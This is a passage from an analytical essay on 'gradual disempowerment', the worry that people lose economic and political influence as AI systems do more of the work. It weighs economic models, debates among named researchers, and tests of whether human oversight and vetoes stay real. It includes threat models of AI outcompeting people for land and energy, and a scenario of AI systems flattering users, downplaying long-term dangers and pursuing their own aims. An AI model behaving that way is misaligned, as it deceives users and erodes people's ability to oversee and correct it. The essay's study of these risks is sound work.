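His categories help to separate two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the milder one, people stay rich or become richer while machines make a growing share of economic decisions, so people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales gives an extreme example in which people keep the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for their own civilisation. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, so people are incapacitated too.

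Domination fits gradual disempowerment less well. Bales points out that AI systems have a reason to control people only while people are useful to them or could threaten them. If a machine economy had no use for human workers, AI systems might never give anyone an order, though they could still need the land people lived on.

Disenfranchisement is the closest to what the argument for gradual disempowerment requires. Bales defines it by comparing the influence people have with the influence they would otherwise have had, so people can be disenfranchised even if nobody was ever in charge.

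### What happens to the argument in each sense

If the argument is that people will lose the ability to steer, critics can reply that people never had it, as Garfinkel does about humanity's long-run future. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people do steer smaller things. A central bank aims for low inflation and a union for higher wages, and AI might make either goal harder to reach. But nobody aims at the overall mix of goods that an economy produces, so this answer leaves out much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

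People aren't necessarily harmed when they stop contributing to an outcome. Suppose a family grows grapes and makes wine at their own vineyard for years, then hires a manager and workers to do all of it. The vineyard still makes the dry wine the family likes, and it would make a sweeter one if they asked. Machines could replace the manager and workers without changing that.

The researcher Tom Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that such a change could be good for people. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, so more capable AI systems that shared their aims might carry out their wishes better than they could. If so, it would be a mistake to refuse to hand over the work.

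Now suppose the vineyard's manager stops reading the family's letters. This year's wine is still dry, because he happens to like it that way, and the family notices nothing. Next year he plants a sweeter grape that sells better, and their complaints have no effect. The wine stopped depending on what the family wanted when he stopped reading, a year before it changed. That is a loss for them whether or not they ever had a plan for the vineyard.

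The argument therefore works best as a claim that outcomes will depend less on what people want. In that form, it avoids the objection that nobody was ever in control. But after the family stopped working, it kept its influence for a long time because it owned the vineyard. So Kulveit and colleagues also need the empirical premise that people who contribute less will end up with less income and less leverage.

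They expect this because most people's money comes from work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of output. If someone loses her job and nothing replaces her wages, she can buy less coffee, and cafés have less reason to cater to her tastes. Oil-funded states are some evidence for the corresponding claim about governments, but their rulers have always needed some people's labour.

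### How a market could stop responding

Suppose people direct a share *s* of all spending and machines direct the rest. People spend a fraction *h* of their money on housing, and machines spend a fraction *m* of theirs on it. If production follows spending, housing's share of output is

*q* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

If people come to want more housing and *h* rises by 10 percentage points, *q* rises by 10*s* points, provided the machines buy the same things as before. Housing's share of output therefore rises by 7 points when people direct 70 per cent of spending, but by only 1 point when they direct 10 per cent.

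Nobody in this economy decided how much housing it should produce. Builders sought profit when *s* was 0.7 and still did after it fell to 0.1. But the outcome now depends much less on what people want, so this kind of influence can disappear even where nobody was steering.

The result is quite different if the machines are buying on people's behalf. Let *r* be the extent to which machines' spending follows a change in what people want, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. Housing's share of output then changes by 10 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*] points:

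| Share of spending that people direct (*s*) | How far machines follow people's wants (*r*) | Change in housing's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 points |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 points |
| 0 | 1 | 10 points |

In the last row, people never buy anything themselves, but the economy responds to them fully. We would therefore learn little about human influence from a statistic showing that machines made 90 per cent of purchases, unless we also knew whose wishes the machines were following.

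The example is simplified. In today's economy, people also direct most of the 30 per cent that isn't consumer spending, through companies and governments. The "people" whose wishes affect the outcome may also be a small group. If the machines follow only their owners' wishes, the owners still have the full 10-point effect when they change their minds, but somebody who owns no machines has no such effect.

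A shrinking share also needn't make people poorer. Suppose total output grows from 100 to 2,000 while the share of spending that people direct falls from 70 to 10 per cent. Their spending rises from 70 to 200. If they then want to move a tenth of it into housing, they get 20 more units of housing, compared with 7 before. When the supply of a good can grow, people may get more of what they want while having less influence over the economy as a whole.

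Land is different because its supply is fixed. If people and machines spend the same fraction of their money on land, people's share of it falls from 70 per cent to 10 per cent. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar point in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects a long period in which services are cheap and people live comfortably. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled many times and competes with people for something scarce, such as land or energy. By then, using an acre to house one family might seem wasteful to a government, or make little economic sense, when the acre could be used for computers.

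### Can people live on what they own?

The obvious objection is that people can earn income from property after their labour loses its value, as the vineyard family does. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that people could own land, businesses and investments, and trade with AI systems as retired people now trade with workers. The law could protect them even if AI systems were collectively far stronger. Everyone else combined could already overpower any one of us, but most of us don't expect them to rob us.

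In another reply, Barnett grants much of the claim about influence but disputes that a loss of relative power must be bad. Europe's aristocrats became less important during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people came to live better. He adds that AI systems may themselves have interests that deserve consideration.

Duvenaud uses the same history for the opposite purpose. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the factories going up, but captured little of the new wealth. Both uses are fair, because Barnett is asking how well people lived and Duvenaud is asking whether ownership preserved the aristocrats' position. But the example weakens Barnett's appeal to property, because the aristocrats' share of the economy shrank even though they kept legal title to what they owned.

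In the same discussion, Ian Turner asked Barnett what would happen if AI systems earned higher returns on capital than people did. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of capital and AI systems with 10 per cent, and people's capital grows by 5 per cent a year while the AI systems' capital grows by 10 per cent. The two groups own equal amounts after about 47 years, and after about 94 years people own only 10 per cent, even though nobody has stolen from them and their own wealth has grown a hundredfold. As with the spread of farming, a difference in growth rates is enough to reverse the proportions.

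This calculation assumes that AI systems themselves own capital. Davidson sees no reason why competition should lead to that. An owner who wants the best return can let an AI system run her investments unsupervised and still keep the profit. Human owners would then earn the returns AI managers could achieve, and all income from capital would go to people. If AI systems did have wages, he thinks competition between cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. A participant in the discussion of his essay objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow.

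Davidson's answer is strong, but the gap in growth rates can also arise in another way. If people and AI systems both earn 10 per cent on their capital, and people spend half of that on living while the AI systems reinvest everything, the growth rates are again 5 and 10 per cent. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everybody some capital and let them spend only the interest. That would protect people from running out of money, but if they spent all the interest, their capital would stay the same size while the rest of the economy grew.

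Ownership also depends on enforcement. Kulveit replied to Davidson that people in Britain or the United States tend to think of property rights as very stable, although these rights depend on the state. Davidson wondered why this would matter more than it does now, since everybody already relies on the state to protect property. Another participant answered that if everyone lives on capital, everyone is in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if she loses her pension, whereas a worker who loses her savings can start again.

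Redistribution has the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government hands out the wealth that AI produces, it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but they rely on it for their income. This would give it economic leverage over them. A universal payment might keep *s* high for decades, since people would have money to spend, but only as long as the government continued to pay.

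Because of property and law, people who lose their work don't automatically lose their influence. Their influence then depends on political institutions, whose reliability Kulveit and colleagues also doubt. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument against the idea that people could live off a small share of the machine economy forever.

### Would the owners lose influence too?

Many people own very little, so even Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated. He disputes the further claim that this will continue until no human has any power. A few dozen people might control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. If their AI systems were aligned, these people could ask the systems whether they were about to lose control and get an honest answer. They would have strong reason to prevent that, and they would be few enough to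 reach an agreement.

In terms of the spending example, such a world has a high *r*, but the machines follow the wishes of a small group. Most people would have lost most of their influence, but humanity as a whole would not have, if a dictator's whims count as human influence, as they do for Bales. Davidson considers this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as one in which aligned AI leaves everyone without power. The number is a guess from notes he describes as very rough.

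Kulveit doubts that the people nominally in charge of a large institution control it. Britain's tax authority is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors were collecting customs for the king in the thirteenth century. At first the king had considerable say over what they collected and could spend the money, but now the revenue is his only in name. An AI system working for a tax authority or a company might likewise serve the institution's interests instead of those of the person at the top.

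One participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. That looks more like a violent takeover, after which the other rulers surrendered. The objection counts against using kings as an example of peaceful decline, but not against the point that income can legally belong to someone who has no say over it.

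Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power. They serve their users imperfectly, but using them still gives an advantage. People come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Governments might want to agree on limits, but each side's AI would have to inspect the other's before trusting it to keep its word, and neither side would allow the first inspection. In the worst version, people can get anything at all only by using systems that spend more than 99 per cent of their effort on their own aims.

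He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought it unlikely. In this story, *r* falls because people accept slightly worse service each time in return for an advantage over their rivals. Each user can see what she gains from her own choice, but the loss comes from everyone's choices together. The story requires somewhat misaligned AI systems, which is Davidson's main point. Kulveit replies that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen.

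### When machines shape what people want

So far, people's wants have been the starting point, and the economy has either responded to them or failed to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture also shapes those wants. If AI systems write most of the songs, news and advertisements, they could change what people ask for.

Suppose AI advertising persuades people to spend 10 points more on virtual worlds, while *s* is still 0.7 and *r* is 0. Production of virtual worlds rises by 7 points. The economy still responds to human preferences exactly as it did before, so a test that varied people's wants would show no loss of influence. But whoever designed the advertising has gained some influence. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar problems.

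Davidson expects consumers to keep culture in check. People would own the AI systems that produced it and have the money to pay for what they liked. People whom AI had exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well. Kulveit answers that this argument treats preferences as fixed, although culture largely creates them.

Another participant suggested that the quantity of content may not matter much. Suppose groups that favour human interests pay for 1 per cent of AI-written content, and groups that favour AI pay for 99 per cent. Even a small budget might be enough to make content as entertaining as people could want. If both kinds were equally entertaining, people could choose the one they found more appealing. This is plausible for films and jokes, but less reassuring about whatever determines which films and jokes people see.

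### Noticing in time and fighting back

Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better once it begins, and they will have powerful AI to help them. He therefore thinks it makes sense to postpone much of the work, unlike work on sudden takeovers, where the first clear sign might come too late.

How much this helps depends on whether people notice the problem while they can still act on it. If they become alarmed while they still direct half of all spending, they can redirect half the economy by spending differently, but at 10 per cent they can redirect only a tenth of it, unless the machines follow their wishes. If Duvenaud is right that the early stages will look good to most people, they may not become alarmed until land or energy runs short.

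Governments found the source of the illegal CFC-11 because scientists had been measuring the gas all along. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements for human influence, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. Davidson's objection is a good reason to concentrate on such measurements now and delay more burdensome interventions, but a weaker reason to delay everything.

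Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people are unlikely to stay passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and Jedlička thinks they neglect resistance that could slow it. English textile workers, for example, destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, so they may find it easier to organise. He also expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to form an opposing bloc. He expects results to differ between Europe, China and the United States because their institutions are very different.

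His examples support only part of this. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he doesn't think current protests against AI are large enough to stop its spread. Hollywood's writers did win rules on the use of AI after a strike in 2023, but the strike would have achieved less if the studios had no longer needed writers.

Duvenaud expects people without jobs to have more time to protest. He thinks a government might therefore restrict their freedom, since it would no longer need them to travel to work or run businesses. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help police predict and prevent unrest. Soldiers who refused to fire brought down the Shah of Iran, but a ruler with automated forces wouldn't have to rely on soldiers.

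Jedlička's criticism is fair to any prediction that people will lose their influence quietly and everywhere. It doesn't show that resistance would still succeed after machines had replaced the people resisting. Together with Davidson's objection, it suggests that most of the opportunity to prevent gradual disempowerment comes while AI is spreading but employers, armies and governments still need people.

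### Who does the work at AI companies, and who decides what it is for?

Suppose an AI company announces that its model now writes nine tenths of its new code and leads a third of its research projects.

Both figures measure contribution. If the model writes all the code for a search tool that an engineer asked for, the tool still exists because she wanted it, and it would have been different if she had wanted something else. "Leading" a project sounds closer to steering, because it may include choosing the next experiment and changing course when one fails. But the person who set the project's goal could still have more influence over the result than the model does, just as the vineyard's owners could have more than its manager.

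If the company adds that its staff still set the research priorities, it is claiming that they steer the research. The claim would be more convincing if the staff also checked the model's work along the way and corrected it when it went wrong, because choosing a goal is only the first part of steering.

Neither the figures nor the claim would show how much the results depend on what people at the company want. One could check whether the company did something else when researchers rejected a direction that an AI system had recommended. One would also have to ask how free the researchers were. If every laboratory has to automate its research to keep up with the others, its staff may set the priorities themselves and still choose the same ones regardless of what they would prefer.

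### When a human veto is real

People could let AI systems do nearly all the work while keeping the ability to step in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they may still have effective rights to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But people can lose all of these and still have a formal right to say no. Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards might remain in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

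Suppose an AI system at a bank decides 600 loan applications a day, and a human reviewer can overrule any of its decisions. In an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds to review each one. She overrules about one a week. Her record alone doesn't show whether the system nearly always does what the bank wants or she can't tell when it doesn't.

The bank could find out by secretly adding 20 badly decided applications each week. If she catches 18 of them, her supervision is real, but if she catches two, the bank would get almost the same loans without her. The test shows what she does when something goes wrong, as a thunderstorm does for the cowboy with placid cattle. It works only if somebody other than the AI system can recognise a bad decision, which becomes harder as the system's work gets more complicated.

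Catching a mistake is also of little use if the bank can't afford to act on it. Suppose the reviewer finds a fault that affects all the system's decisions, so the only remedy is to switch the system off for a week. This costs $100,000 while the bank still employs loan officers who can take over, but $10 million after it has dismissed them. The bank would once have switched the system off for any fault likely to cost more than $100,000, but now it tolerates any fault likely to cost less than $10 million. The reviewer has the same authority and skill as before, but her veto is worth using in far fewer cases.

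Competition can likewise make a veto more damaging to whoever uses it. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans involved in important decisions and then find that they can't realistically keep the promise. Disappointed voters may elect someone else who makes the same promise. If every country that overrules its AI systems falls behind those that don't, each government may have a working off switch that it never dares to use. An agreement between the countries could make the switches usable again, because no country would then fall behind by using its own.

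British monarchs still have the legal right to refuse assent to a bill that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since 1708. A king who tried it today would probably lose the right, and perhaps the throne. The people who set an AI company's research priorities have more control than that if they can cancel a project that their AI systems recommend and their competitors are pursuing, and the work then stops.
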